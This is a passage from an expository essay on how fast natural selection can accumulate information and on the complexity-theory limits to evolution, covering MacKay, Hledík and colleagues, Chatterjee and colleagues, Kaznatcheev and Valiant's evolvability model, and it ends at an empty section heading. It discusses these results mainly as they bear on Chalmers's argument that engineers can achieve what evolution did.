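Without sex, the only source of variation is mutation, which flips sites at random. Suppose three quarters of a genome's sites are good and an average of one site flips per child. Flips hit good sites three times as often as bad ones, so the average child loses half a good site. The flips also make the children differ, typically by about one site, and keeping the fitter half raises the average by about one site. The net gain is half a site, which MacKay counts as one bit. With four flips per child, the spread doubles to two sites, but the average loss also rises to two, so the gain disappears. The best possible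 gain is 1/(8(*f* − 1/2)) sites per generation, where *f* is the fraction of good sites, regardless of the genome's size.

With sex, a child takes each site at random from one parent or the other. Some children get more of the good sites than others, but the average child is as fit as its parents, so this variation has no cost. Where the parents differ at many sites, the number of good ones a child inherits varies like the number of heads in a long series of coin tosses, with a spread proportional to √*G*. Selection then gains about

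0.62 × √(*f*(1 − *f*)*G*) sites per generation.

For 100 million sites, three quarters of them good, the gain is about 2,700 sites, or 5,400 bits, in one generation. For a genome of 1,000 sites that starts out random, the theory predicts that every site will be good after about 80 generations with sex and about 2,000 without it. Simulations with 1,000 individuals closely matched the predicted curve for sexual reproduction.

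Worden calls the additive fitness in this model absurd. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell works only if every enzyme in it works, so he thinks fitness is more like a product, where one zero makes the whole product zero. If each good site multiplies fitness by the same amount, replacing the sum with a product doesn't change which children survive in MacKay's model, because the highest-ranked children survive and the ranking stays the same. But the zeros are a problem, because a population can't gradually improve an organ that does nothing until it is complete.

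MacKay tested one kind of interaction by rewarding pairs of sites only when the two differed. Sex was a disadvantage at first because it split up well-matched pairs, but the sexual population eventually became fitter. Another limitation is that his population starts with random genomes, so half its members already have the good version of any given site. Sex sorts variants quickly once they are common, but a new mutation begins in a single individual.

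Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit that explains much of the disagreement. They define the information in a genome by how far selection narrows the outcomes that mutation and chance would otherwise produce. If selection fixes *n* letters of DNA, a population that evolved again under identical conditions would end up with the same *n* letters, and the genome holds 2*n* bits. The information a population gains in one generation is at most

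*k* × *N* × *C* bits,

where *N* is now the population size, and *k* is 1 without sex and 2 when selection acts on both parents. *C* measures how unequally individuals reproduce. If everyone has the same expected number of offspring, *C* is zero. If half have none and the rest have twice the average, *C* is one bit, so a sexual population of 10,000 could gain up to 20,000 bits.

A population approaches this limit only when selection on each site is weak. Much of strong selection is wasted on making a variant spread quickly, when only whether it spreads matters in the end. At the extreme, where only carriers of one variant reproduce, a population of any size gains only one bit for each unit of *C*. Hledík and colleagues say this is why Kimura and Worden, who left chance out of their calculations, got much tighter limits. In one of their simulations, 40 individuals with 1,000 weakly selected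 sites maintained 88 bits, less than a tenth of a bit per site, with very small differences in fitness.

One bit per generation is a reasonable round figure for strong selection on a few variants, but possibly too low for weak selection on many.

Selection also has to protect the information a genome already holds. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, a blog post, reports that mammals miscopy about one DNA letter in 100 million per generation. A genome with 100 million useful letters would therefore suffer one harmful error per birth, and if each error takes one death to remove, maintenance uses up most of the available selection. A later summary, *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, explains why sex relaxes this limit. If individuals carry *N* harmful mutations on average, the number typically varies by about √*N*, so removing the worse half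 of the population lowers the average by about √*N* at once. The largest genome that selection can maintain then grows as the inverse square of the mutation rate, which would allow about 10¹⁶ letters instead of 10⁸. This again assumes that the effects of harmful mutations add up.

### Bits from trials and bits from generations

Doubling the number of trials lets blind search find only one more bit, but selection can store roughly twice as many bits when the number of generations doubles.

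A rate of one bit per generation may be too high for traits that evolve one step at a time. Worden considers a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20 per cent. Only one individual in about 10¹² would have it by chance, so he divides it into ten steps of four bits, each of which raises fitness by 2 per cent. One individual in 16 has the right variant for a given step, and that variant takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population. The whole organ takes 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. The table applies both rates to the human line.

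| Stage of the human line | Generations | Blind search | Selection at 0.03 bits per generation | Selection at 1 bit per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First nervous systems to the split from gorillas | 10⁸ to 7 × 10⁹ | 103 bits | 3 million to 200 million bits | 100 million to 7 billion bits |
| Split from gorillas to the present | 400,000 | 45 bits | 12,000 bits | 400,000 bits |

Baum estimates that the program in human DNA contains 80 million bits, which is far out of reach for blind search but within reach of selection even at the slower rate. The highest figure in the table exceeds the 6 billion bits that the human genome could hold, so in that case genome size would be the tighter limit. All of the figures for selection assume that some improvement was always available.

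Worden uses the same kind of multiplication to estimate how much of the human brain is new. He counts 100 million generations of animals with brains and allots a tenth of a bit per generation to brain design, for a total of 10 million bits. The human brain expanded during the last 2 million years, which is less than 1 per cent of the time that brains have existed. He concludes that we share about 99 per cent of our brain design with other primates, and that language must mostly reuse older abilities.

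The calculation doesn't establish the conclusion, though the conclusion may well be right. Two million years is about 80,000 human generations (Worden writes 10,000), which at a tenth of a bit each gives at most 8,000 bits. But 10 million bits is also a maximum, and if brains before ours had accumulated far less, the recent share could be much larger than 1 per cent.

Worden also rejects a proposal by the linguist Noam Chomsky and colleagues that a single event within the last 200,000 years gave people "merge", the operation that combines phrases into larger ones. He supposes that merge took 24 bits of new design. In a breeding population of about 2¹³ people, the chance that somebody had all 24 bits right would be about one in 2,000 per generation. But 200,000 years contain about 8,000 generations, so on his own assumptions the right combination should have appeared about four times. Nobody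 knows how many bits merge would take, but even a small population of apes could have made a blind jump of 24 bits in that time.

### Searching on a plateau

On a plateau, everyone has the same expected number of offspring, so *C* is zero. By the limit that Hledík and colleagues proved, selection then stores no information, however large the population. In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) worked out how long a population starting on a plateau would take to find a new function.

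Their key variable is *L*, the length of the DNA sequence that has to change. They pick one ideal sequence and count any sequence as a success if it differs from the ideal in at most a fraction *c* of its positions, which biologists would call a broad peak. With *L* = 100 and *c* = 1/10, about 10¹⁸ sequences succeed. The fitness landscape is flat everywhere else, and the population reproduces asexually and takes up one mutation at a time, so it moves at random between neighbouring sequences.

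According to their first theorem, the expected time grows exponentially with *L* if *c* is below three quarters and only polynomially if it is three quarters or more. The boundary follows from the four-letter alphabet. If a sequence is half right, the next mutation hits a wrong letter half the time, but only one of the three possible replacements is correct, so the chance of moving closer to the target is 1/6. The other half of the time, the mutation replaces a correct letter with a wrong one. The sequence is therefore three times as likely to move away from the target as towards it. The two chances are equal when three quarters of the letters are wrong, which is also the average for random sequences.

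The polynomial case is therefore less encouraging than it sounds. A peak that includes every sequence with up to three quarters of its letters wrong covers about half of all sequences, so random guessing would find it in about two tries on average.

For a gene of 1,000 letters, about the average length in bacteria, only about one sequence in 10⁶⁴ has at least half its letters right. If the peak includes all of those sequences, the search is expected to take about 10⁶⁵ generations. Even the fastest-dividing bacteria have had only about 10¹⁴.

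The second theorem shows that if one population's search takes exponential time and starts far from the target, a polynomial number of independent searches still has almost no chance of finding the target in polynomial time. Chatterjee and colleagues consider 10²⁴ populations of a million bacteria each, which together are roughly as many bacteria as are now alive. The chance that any of these populations finds the half-right gene within 10¹⁴ generations is below 10⁻²⁶.

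Their third theorem applies to a space with many broad peaks scattered at random. More peaks shorten the search, but the time still grows exponentially with *L* unless the number of peaks also grows fast enough with *L*. In the example with 1,000 letters, 10³⁰ separate peaks would shorten a search of 10⁶⁵ generations to roughly 10³⁵.

Sexual recombination doesn't make the search feasible either. Chatterjee and colleagues cite earlier results that recombination shortens the discovery time by at most a factor proportional to *L*, which would reduce 10⁶⁵ generations to 10⁶² at best. The large gains in MacKay's model came from selecting fitter individuals over less fit ones, and on a plateau all individuals are equally fit.

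Selection could be much faster than blind search even if each correct letter helped only very slightly. Suppose each one raised reproduction by one part in 100,000 in a population of a million. By the standard formula, a mutation that corrected a letter would be about 22,000 times as likely to spread through the whole population as one that spoiled it. If bacteria miscopied one letter in 10 billion, they would correct 750 wrong letters in roughly 20 billion generations, well within the 10¹⁴ generations they have had. However, this requires each correct letter to help independently of the others. Some fitness landscapes take exponential time to climb even though they slope upwards from every starting point.

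Whether these theorems apply to real genes depends on how flat the fitness landscape is around a new function. Chatterjee and colleagues justify assuming a flat landscape in two ways. First, they argue that a sequence which performs a function too weakly for selection to act on it is no better than one that doesn't perform it at all. Second, they start from a rugged landscape and level the hills that are too low to count as a success, arguing that a population would only get stuck on them. But if high hills tend to stand next to low ones, levelling the low ones makes the search look harder than it is, because a population on a low hill is much better placed than one starting from a random sequence.

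### Restarting from a nearby gene

Chatterjee and colleagues' negative results led them to look for a mechanism that evolution could have used instead, and they propose one they call a regeneration process. A cell sometimes copies a gene by accident, and the spare copy can change while the original keeps working. If the original is *k* mutations away from a useful new gene, each spare copy starts a new search from that distance, and the original can be copied again as long as it survives.

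A single copy of the gene that starts close to the target still has an exponential expected search time, because it will probably drift away and then have to search the whole space. But it has a small chance of mutating straight to the target first, and that chance shrinks only polynomially as the gene gets longer.

If a gene of 1,000 letters has two wrong, the first mutation corrects one of them with probability 2/3,000, and the next corrects the other with probability 1/3,000, so about one copy in 4.5 million goes directly to the target. The search can succeed even if the rest never get there, because new copies keep arriving. For a gene of *L* letters that starts with *k* wrong, Chatterjee and colleagues prove that about *L*ᵏ⁺¹ searches make success very likely, even without selection. Since *k* stays fixed while *L* grows, the number of searches is polynomial in *L*.

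This polynomial number of searches is feasible only if *k* is small. With 1,000 letters, the bound is a billion searches for *k* = 2 and 10³³ for *k* = 10. The larger figure is within a factor of about 30,000 of the number of cells with a new mutation in the history of life. Each additional mutation multiplies the bound by a thousand, so regeneration works for new functions close to old ones but hardly at all for distant ones.

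The theorem strengthens Maynard Smith's reply to Salisbury by showing why the steady supply of copies matters as well as the starting point. It also yields a testable prediction. If biologists used *k* mutations to disable a known gene and let many copies evolve, most copies should never recover the function, but a polynomial number of attempts should be enough for one to recover it.

Chatterjee and colleagues mention that blind search could also succeed if some functions are so common among sequences that a large random sample contains them. They think this could work for short sequences but not for long ones. Work by Martin and colleagues suggests that this possibility may matter more than Chatterjee and colleagues think, because mutations produce some forms far more often than others. A 21-character program can print "01" 500 times, so a monkey typing programs at random would produce that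 1,000-character string vastly more often than a monkey typing the string directly. Similarly, forms that a short genetic recipe can specify turn up often.

RNA, a molecule related to DNA that folds into various shapes, is one example. Researchers have catalogued 68 broad shapes among natural RNA molecules 126 letters long. All 68 are among the 96 shapes that random sequences produce most often, out of about 10¹² possible shapes. Singling out one of those 96 takes fewer than seven bits, compared with about 40 bits for one of 10¹². Blind variation can therefore achieve more than the number of possible shapes suggests, provided that a common shape is good enough. Martin and colleagues note that a random sequence with the right shape would still be unlikely to perform a given biological function.

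### Did the search for longer proteins stall?

*The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition* (Muro, Ballesteros and colleagues, 2025) argues that evolution met a search problem of this kind and escaped it. Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals and plants. For almost half the history of life, there were only simpler cells such as bacteria. The paper proposes that evolution made cells more complex by lengthening proteins until the search for longer ones became computationally unfeasible, and that eukaryotes arose when evolution found another way to regulate genes.

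In a comparison of 6,519 species, average gene and protein lengths rise together in bacteria, at three DNA letters per amino acid. Above an average gene length of about 1,500 letters, average protein length stays at around 500 amino acids while genes continue to get longer. The average human gene is about 68,000 letters long. Nearly all the extra length is non-coding DNA, which doesn't specify amino acids but can affect how a cell uses the gene, for instance by letting one gene produce several proteins.

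Muro and colleagues compare this change to a pattern in NP-hard problems such as map colouring, where instances go from easy to hard and back to easy. They measure the difficulty of the search as the time evolution took to reach a group of organisms, divided by the group's average gene length. This measure peaks where the average gene length is around 1,500 letters. In their model of gene growth, genes reached that length about 2.6 billion years ago, which is within the 2.9 to 2.3 billion years that other researchers give for the origin of eukaryotes.

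The data clearly show protein length levelling off, but the evidence that a hard search caused this is much weaker. The measure of difficulty, elapsed time divided by gene length, would peak whether or not anything was hard to find. In the model, average gene length grows exponentially from 554 letters. When any quantity grows exponentially, elapsed time divided by its size rises and then falls, peaking when the quantity reaches *e* (about 2.72) times its starting value. A savings account with a fixed interest rate would show the same peak. Here the peak comes at 2.72 × 554, or about 1,500 letters. Proteins stop lengthening at about the same point, which is interesting but doesn't show how many candidates evolution had to try.

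The measure also gives bacteria a low difficulty because Muro and colleagues date each group by when its ancestors separated from ours, and those of bacteria separated very early. But bacteria have been evolving for as long as we have.

The comparison with NP-hard problems is loose as well. In map colouring, the hard cases appear at a particular number of borders per region. With few borders, almost any colouring works, and with very many, it soon becomes obvious that none does. Adding regions at the critical ratio makes the problem harder and doesn't bring back an easy phase. Nobody has shown that gene length corresponds to the number of borders per region.

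Evolution has found plenty of proteins longer than 500 amino acids. In zebrafish the average is 538 with a standard deviation of 562, so many are over 1,000. Evolution could have found such proteins in shorter sections, as Dryden and colleagues suggested. Muro and colleagues cite research suggesting that the resources needed to make long proteins and the time they take to fold limit their length. Either would explain why protein length levelled off, even if evolution was able to find longer ones. Muro and colleagues also acknowledge that they reconstruct history from living species, and that their model treats evolution as a random walk and leaves out the formation of new species.

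## Limits that complexity theory places on selection

Computer scientists have proved that on certain fitness landscapes, a population can have a beneficial mutation available at every moment and still need exponentially many such mutations to reach a peak. They have also identified some of the targets that selection can and can't reach in polynomial time. This matters for the tractable reading, because a series of small improvements leading to human minds would not have been enough if it was too long.

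### Climbs that take exponentially long

In a genome of three sites, fitness could rise along the sequence 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. Each genotype is one mutation from the next, and 100 is the only peak. A population that follows the whole sequence takes seven steps to reach a genotype that was one mutation away at the start. With 100 sites, a sequence built the same way has 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 steps, or about 10³⁰.

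Mathematicians have known of such landscapes for decades, but some search rules climb them easily, as Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026) point out in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*. A population that always took the most beneficial mutation would go from 000 to 100 in one step. One that picked at random among the beneficial mutations would take about three steps on average. A more worrying landscape would be slow to climb whichever beneficial mutations the population took.

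The computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev showed that a standard model in biology, the NK model, contains landscapes like that. In this model, a genome has *n* loci (sites), each with two possible alleles, or versions. Each locus's contribution to fitness depends on its own allele and on the alleles at *K* other loci, and the genotype's fitness is the sum of these contributions. With *K* = 0 there is no epistasis, and each locus has a best allele whatever the others are. With 100 loci and *K* = 2, eight numbers specify the possible contributions of each locus, so 800 numbers determine the fitness of all 2¹⁰⁰ genotypes.

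Earlier researchers proved that finding the highest peak in an NK landscape is NP-hard when *K* is 2 or more. Biologists took little interest because few of them expect evolution to find the best genotype. But they often assume that a population is at a local peak or will soon reach one. Kaznatcheev (2013) tested that weaker assumption in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*.

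He used a class of problems called PLS, short for polynomial local search. A problem belongs to PLS if three fast procedures exist for it:

- one that supplies a starting candidate
- one that computes a candidate's fitness
- one that takes a candidate and either finds a fitter one or reports that it is a local peak.

In a PLS (polynomial local search) problem, the task is to find any local peak. At least one always exists, because fitness can't rise forever among a finite number of candidates. Each step is quick, so the only difficulty is the number of steps. A problem is PLS-complete if a fast solution to it would give a fast solution to every problem in PLS. Most computer scientists believe no fast solution exists, but nobody has proved it.

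Kaznatcheev's proof translates a known PLS-complete problem, weighted 2SAT, into an NK landscape. In weighted 2SAT, a player sets variables to true or false. Each clause, such as "A or not B", is worth a set number of points if it is true, and the player changes one variable at a time to raise the score. In the landscape, every variable and every clause has its own locus. A clause's locus depends on the loci of its two variables, so *K* = 2. It contributes the clause's points if the clause is true, and one extra point if the locus itself has allele 1. Allele 1 is therefore always better at the clause loci, so they all have it at any peak. Once they do, the only improvements left are those of the original problem, so anyone who could find peaks quickly could also solve weighted 2SAT quickly.

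If PLS-complete problems cannot be solved quickly, then no evolutionary process that a computer could simulate in polynomial time can quickly find a local peak in every NK landscape with *K* = 2. This limit applies even if the process includes sex, recombination, random drift or mechanisms that nobody has discovered.

Another of Kaznatcheev's results needs no unproven conjecture, but applies only to populations that climb by one beneficial mutation at a time. For some constant *c* above zero, there are landscapes with *n* loci and starting genotypes from which every upward path to a peak has at least 2^(*cn*) steps. The paper doesn't give a value for *c*, which greatly affects this minimum. If *c* were 0.01, a landscape with 1,000 loci could require only about a thousand steps, while one with 10,000 loci could require about 10³⁰.

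### Short paths that selection misses

Adaptation can be slow even when a short upward path exists. Sign epistasis means that a mutation is beneficial with some alleles elsewhere in the genome and harmful with others. It is reciprocal when each of two mutations determines whether the other is beneficial or harmful, for example when either one alone is harmful but the two together are beneficial. Kaznatcheev shows that a landscape without reciprocal sign epistasis has only one peak, and that every genotype has an upward path to it that changes each locus that differs from the peak exactly once. The three-site landscape is an example.

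But a population has no map, and other beneficial mutations may lead it away from the short path. Kaznatcheev considers a population in which selection is strong and mutations are rare, so that each beneficial mutation spreads to everyone before the next arises. At each step it moves to a fitter neighbour chosen at random. Adapting a theorem by Jiří Matoušek and Tibor Szabó about algorithms for linear programming, he shows that some landscapes with a single peak and no reciprocal sign epistasis almost always take such a population at least

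e^(*c* × *n*^(1/3)) steps,

where *c* is again an unspecified positive constant. This number eventually exceeds any polynomial, though it grows far more slowly than 2ⁿ. If *c* were 1, it would be about 22,000 steps for 1,000 loci and about 10⁴³ for a million.

According to the review *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026), Kaznatcheev showed in 2019 that always taking the fittest neighbour also fails on some landscapes without reciprocal sign epistasis. In one of his examples, a genome has just 120 loci and a new mutation spreads through the whole population every second. Reaching the peak would still take longer than the time since the Big Bang, about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds. Even the fastest-dividing bacteria have had only about 10¹⁴ generations.

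In this example, a genome of 120 loci has about 1.3 × 10³⁶ genotypes, and some 3 × 10³⁷ cells have carried a new mutation. If each of those cells had carried a random genotype, at least one would probably have been at the peak, so the number of organisms isn't the obstacle. But evolution by selection doesn't sample genotypes at random, because offspring resemble their parents and the steps of a climb have to come one after another.

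### Which patterns of epistasis allow long climbs

These theorems would matter less if long climbs needed implausibly complicated interactions between loci, so Kaznatcheev and several co-authors have looked for the simplest patterns of interaction that allow long climbs. They draw a network that joins interacting loci and ask how its shape limits the length of a climb.

Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons (2019), in *Representing Fitness Landscapes by Valued Constraints*, proved that climbs are short if the network is a tree (it has no loops) and each locus has two alleles. With *n* loci, no upward path is then longer than *n*(*n* + 1)/2 steps, which is 5,050 when *n* is 100. This limit holds whichever beneficial mutation spreads at each step.

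The theorem rules out exponentially long upward paths only when each locus has two alleles and the interactions form a tree. With three alleles per locus, some upward paths can be exponentially long even if the loci form a chain in which each interacts only with the next. DNA has four possible letters at each site, so the theorem doesn't apply to real sequences even if their interactions form a tree. With two alleles, a few loops in the network of interactions are enough to make some paths exponentially long.

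Later work measures the complexity of a network by its pathwidth. This is defined using arrangements of the loci in a row of overlapping groups, where every two loci that interact share a group and each locus appears only in consecutive groups. The pathwidth is one less than the size of the largest group in the arrangement that keeps that group as small as possible. A chain has a pathwidth of 1 because groups of two are enough.

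In *Steepest ascent can be exponential in bounded treewidth problems*, Cohen, Cooper and colleagues (2019) constructed landscapes on which a population that always moves to its fittest neighbour takes exponentially many steps to reach a peak. Their networks had a pathwidth of 7. Kaznatcheev and Volgering report that later constructions reduced this to 4 and then to 2, the lowest possible. Kaznatcheev and Volgering's own construction joins groups of eight loci into a chain with a pathwidth of 3. Every upward path from one particular starting genotype is exponentially long, so any rule that accepts only improvements will take exponentially many steps from there. They conjecture that no network with a pathwidth of 2 can make every upward path this long.

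| Interactions between loci | Alleles | Length of upward paths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | At most *n* steps |
| A tree | 2 | At most *n*(*n* + 1)/2 steps |
| A chain | 3 | Some can be exponential |
| Pathwidth 2, each locus interacting with at most three others | 2 | Some can be exponential, including the steepest |
| Pathwidth 3 | 2 | All can be exponential from a chosen start |

Long climbs therefore don't require every gene to interact with every other, but they do require carefully chosen fitness values. The researchers designed each landscape to be slow to climb, and a random network with the same pathwidth may have only short climbs.

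Landscapes with a low pathwidth are hard only for hill-climbing processes, because an algorithm that can read the list of fitness contributions can work along the row of groups and find the highest peak in polynomial time. For such a landscape, an engineer who knew how the parts interacted could quickly find a design that evolution would take longer than the age of the universe to reach. Chalmers and others argue that engineers can do what evolution did. These landscapes also suggest that a problem that is hard for evolution needn't be hard for engineers. But using this method to design intelligence would require a list of how genes contribute to it, which nobody has.

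### Populations that keep improving

Kaznatcheev thinks that biologists should stop assuming that organisms are at fitness peaks. On a hard landscape, a population would keep finding improvements for as long as anyone could observe it. *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution*, a University of Oxford news item on his 2019 paper, summarises the idea as a mountain that has become a maze. Kaznatcheev suggests describing organisms as "adapting to" their environment instead of "adapted for" it. He also suggests that endless climbs could explain why some features of life, such as its complexity, seem to keep increasing.

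If he is right, we can infer little about the time needed to evolve a mind from a theorem about the time needed to reach a peak. A brain doesn't have to be a peak, because human intelligence only required our ancestors to reach a certain level of ability, and they could have done so while many further improvements remained. It also follows that the existence of human minds doesn't prove the landscape was easy, since populations keep getting fitter on hard landscapes too.

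Human-level intelligence could still be out of reach on a hard landscape if it lay far along a very long path. But if a path had 4 × 10¹⁷ steps and each raised reproduction by one part in a million, the last genotype would leave more offspring than the first by a factor with over 170 billion digits. That is impossible, so nearly all the steps on a path that long must bring far smaller gains.

If fitness can rise a millionfold between the start of a climb and its peak, at most about 1.4 million steps can each have an advantage of one part in 100,000 or more. In a population of 10,000, chance largely decides the fate of mutations with smaller advantages. An exponentially long climb would therefore be nearly flat for most of its length to a real population. Large improvements could lie beyond the flat stretches, but the population would have to find them mostly by drifting.

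Kaznatcheev's theorems count any increase in fitness as a step, however small, so they leave this out. They also assume a fixed landscape, which he acknowledges is accurate only over short or moderate periods, because organisms change their surroundings and each other. No environment stays the same for 10¹⁴ generations, let alone 10¹⁷. A change could interrupt a long climb or open a shortcut, and we can't infer from the theorems which is more likely.

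Populations on typical landscapes may also face a different obstacle from those on the worst ones. Srivastava and colleagues report that when the contributions in an NK model are random and each locus interacts with only a few others, upward paths between distant genotypes almost never exist in large genomes. Pairs of mutations with reciprocal sign epistasis block these paths. A population on such a landscape would stop at a nearby local peak long before the length of the climb became a problem.

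Srivastava and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about nature from the work on long paths. They describe the models as gross oversimplifications of how evolution works, and nobody knows whether such landscapes are common in nature or exist there at all. They also consider the question underexplored, because biologists have studied populations getting stuck on a peak far more than populations taking too long to find one. Researchers have measured only small parts of real fitness landscapes, and it is hard to tell from those parts whether a path across thousands of loci is exponentially long.

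### Valiant's definition of evolvability

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant studied the speed of evolution by asking what selection can reliably achieve. Darwin had identified a necessary condition for evolving something like an eye, a path of small steps towards it. In *Evolvability* (2009), Valiant looked for conditions that would be sufficient for such paths to be followed "as routinely and efficiently as they apparently are". Darwin's mechanism could be correct and still leave that question open, since mutation and selection might need a billion years or 10¹⁰⁰ years to produce the same result. Scott Aaronson's 2011 essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* uses Valiant's theory as an example of why the difference between polynomial and exponential time matters to science.

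Valiant's answer treats evolution as a restricted kind of learning. The parts of the model are as follows:

1. An organism meets conditions described by *n* variables, each either true or false. A variable might record whether a cell is making a certain protein.
2. An ideal function gives the best response to each of the 2ⁿ combinations of conditions, such as whether to make another protein.
3. The genome contains a representation of some function, which is how the organism actually responds.
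4. Performance measures how well the two agree. Each experience adds 1 if the organism's response is the ideal one and subtracts 1 if it isn't, and performance is the average over all conditions, weighted by how often they occur. An organism that responds correctly 75 per cent of the time has a performance of 0.5.
5. Mutation offers a limited number of variants in each generation, at most some polynomial in *n* and 1/ε, where ε is the error that evolution may leave.
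6. Each variant goes through a polynomial number of random experiences. If some variants do better than the current genome by a clear margin, one of them replaces it. If none does, a variant with about the same performance takes over, or the current genome stays.

A class of ideal functions is evolvable if this process reaches performance above 1 − ε within a polynomial number of generations, with probability above 1 − ε. It must do so from any starting genome and for every function in the class. The definition covers a whole class because a single function could be built into the genome, which would make the problem trivial.

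The important restriction in Valiant's model is that selection depends only on which variants perform better overall. An ordinary learner, by contrast, can look at a particular mistake and work out what caused it.

### Functions that can and can't evolve

Valiant proved that monotone conjunctions are evolvable if every combination of true and false values is equally common. A monotone conjunction requires several variables to be true at once, such as "A and B and C". A mutation can add a variable, remove one or swap one for another, which gives about *n*² variants when there are *n* variables to choose from. The table follows one possible path towards "A and B and C".

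| Rule in the genome | Correct responses | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 1/8 | −0.75 |
| D | 1/2 | 0 |
| A and D | 3/4 | 0.5 |
| A and B and D | 7/8 | 0.75 |
| A and B and C and D | 15/16 | 0.875 |
| A and B and C | 1 | 1 |

Adding D helps at first, although the ideal function doesn't use it, because it makes the organism's output "yes" less often. Once A, B and C are all in place, D only causes mistakes, so removing it improves performance. At every stage some mutation raises performance by a detectable amount, so evolution reaches the ideal function without luck. The same is true of monotone disjunctions, such as "A or B or C".

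The number of generations in Valiant's proof grows only as *n* × log(*n*/ε). For 100 variables and an ε of 0.1, that is about 700, apart from a constant factor. The number of experiences is far larger. The proof uses roughly (*n*/ε)⁶ for each variant, or 10¹⁸ in this example, and there are about 10,000 variants. In a population of ten million apes, each ape would need about 10¹⁵ experiences in a generation, which is impossible. Fewer may well be enough, because Valiant was showing only that a polynomial number suffices. But his definition would count the class as evolvable even if the larger number were necessary, so a class that is evolvable in his sense could still require more experiences than a particular species can have.

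The requirement that all combinations be equally common is also unrealistic, because real conditions tend to occur together, as dark skies and rain do. Diochnos (2021), in *On the Evolvability of Monotone Conjunctions with an Evolutionary Mutation Mechanism*, reports an earlier proof that Valiant's method still works when each variable is true with a probability other than one half, as long as that probability is the same for every variable. The variables must still be independent.

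Parity functions are not evolvable. A parity function picks out some of the variables and returns true if an odd number of them are true. Suppose the ideal function uses A, B and C, and the genome uses A and B. The two differ exactly when C is true, which is half the time, so performance is zero. Every other wrong parity function also has a performance of zero, including one that uses D, E and F, so having two of the three variables correct brings no benefit. The fitness landscape is flat except at the right function, which could be any of the 2ⁿ parity functions on n variables.

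No choice of representation makes parity functions evolvable in Valiant's theory, and the proof doesn't rely on a conjecture such as P ≠ NP. Yet parity functions are easy to learn from examples. Each example gives an equation about which of the *n* variables matter, and a learner with somewhat more than *n* examples can usually solve the equations. Valiant concedes that parity functions look biologically unnatural, but says his theory predicts this because evolution could not depend on producing them.

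The distinction matters little when there are few variables. Only 1,024 parity functions exist on ten variables, and a population of bacteria could try them all. Even on 100 variables there are only about 10³⁰, fewer than the number of cells that have carried a new mutation.

### Evolution as a limited learner

In 2008 Vitaly Feldman proved that a class of functions is evolvable in Valiant's model if and only if it can be learned using correlational queries. In such a query, the learner proposes a function and receives an estimate of how closely that function agrees with the target on average, but never sees an example. Kaznatcheev therefore describes evolution in this model as a restricted form of statistical learning, in which a learner works from averages over many examples.

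The equivalence is more useful for ruling things out than for explaining what happened. A class that can't be learned from correlational queries isn't evolvable under any mutation scheme. A class that can be learned this way is evolvable under some scheme, but that scheme may be nothing like what happens to DNA, because Valiant allows any mutation that a randomised computer program could produce in polynomial time. The equivalence also doesn't explain how organisms got a suitable scheme. Valiant supposes that biology has made "a sophisticated selection" of the functions it can evolve.

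In Valiant's model, an engineer with examples of the ideal response can do everything evolution can, because the engineer can use the examples to calculate each variant's performance. The engineer can also learn parity functions, which evolution can't. This supports the step in Chalmers's argument where he infers what people can do from what evolution did. If selection reached some ability in a polynomial number of generations and trials, people could learn it in polynomial time too.

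The support has two weaknesses. First, a polynomial amount of computation may still be far more than any engineer can perform. Second, the engineer needs examples of the best response to each situation, which the births and deaths of organisms supplied automatically to evolution. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues instead gave Dr Ingenia examples of human behaviour, but people often don't respond in the way that would leave the most descendants.

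Valiant's model keeps a single genome in each generation, although that genome can stand for a whole population's genes. He leaves open whether real evolution is more powerful than the model, but conjectures that it still couldn't do more than a learner given examples could do in polynomial time.

### Moving targets, sex and stages

In *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010), Kanade and colleagues relaxed the assumption that the ideal function stays the same, letting it change slightly from one generation to the next. They proved that a process can follow a moving target if it improves by at least some minimum amount in every generation, according to *Evolving a Vector Space with any Generating Set* (2017). The target must move slowly enough that each generation gains more than it loses.

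Evolution may tolerate only very slow change in the ideal function. When that function is a polynomial, the same 2017 paper gives a speed limit that is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions raised to the polynomial's degree. With 100 dimensions and a degree of three, the ideal function could change by only about one part in a million per generation. Faster change might leave the population permanently behind, though the limit is a worst-case guarantee and a typical change could do less harm.

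In 2011 Varun Kanade added recombination to the model. He showed that it can greatly reduce the number of generations needed to evolve some functions, including conjunctions under certain distributions, though it requires a larger population. This matches MacKay's simulations, in which sex let selection improve many sites at once. Recombination doesn't make parity functions evolvable, because partly correct genomes still perform no better than others, so there are no partial improvements to combine.

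Complex organs require more than conjunctions, and Valiant proposes that evolution built them in stages. He calls this process evolvable target pursuit. In each stage, selection moves organisms toward an ideal function simple enough to evolve. The outputs of the resulting functions then become inputs to the next stage. For example, a circuit that detects "A and B" can supply one input to a later circuit that detects "(A and B) or C". Repeating this can build circuits of any complexity, as long as each layer is useful when it appears.

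Evolution in stages can even produce functions that evolution in a single stage can't. Evolution can't reach a parity function on 100 variables if only the finished function is useful. But computing that function takes only 99 small steps: take the parity of two variables, combine the result with a third, and so on. If the environment rewarded each partial result in turn, evolution could easily reach the full function, since each step involves only two inputs.

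Rich and colleagues proved that adapting a mind to an arbitrary environment is hard, and evolvable target pursuit suggests one way Earth's environment could have been easier. Valiant argues that the idea would also explain why organisms consist of many small modules, since each stage can add only something fairly simple.

His account still involves luck. Evolution succeeds predictably within a stage, but he writes that each target becomes evolvable through a "serendipitous combination" of the environment and the results of earlier stages. The theory doesn't make it likely that the targets will arrive in a usable order, or that the sequence will lead from worms to apes and then to people. Human-like minds could be common if most planets with animals have such a sequence, but if almost none do, our evolution could have been a fluke even if every stage on Earth was quick and reliable.

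## What measured fitness landscapes and evolution experiments show

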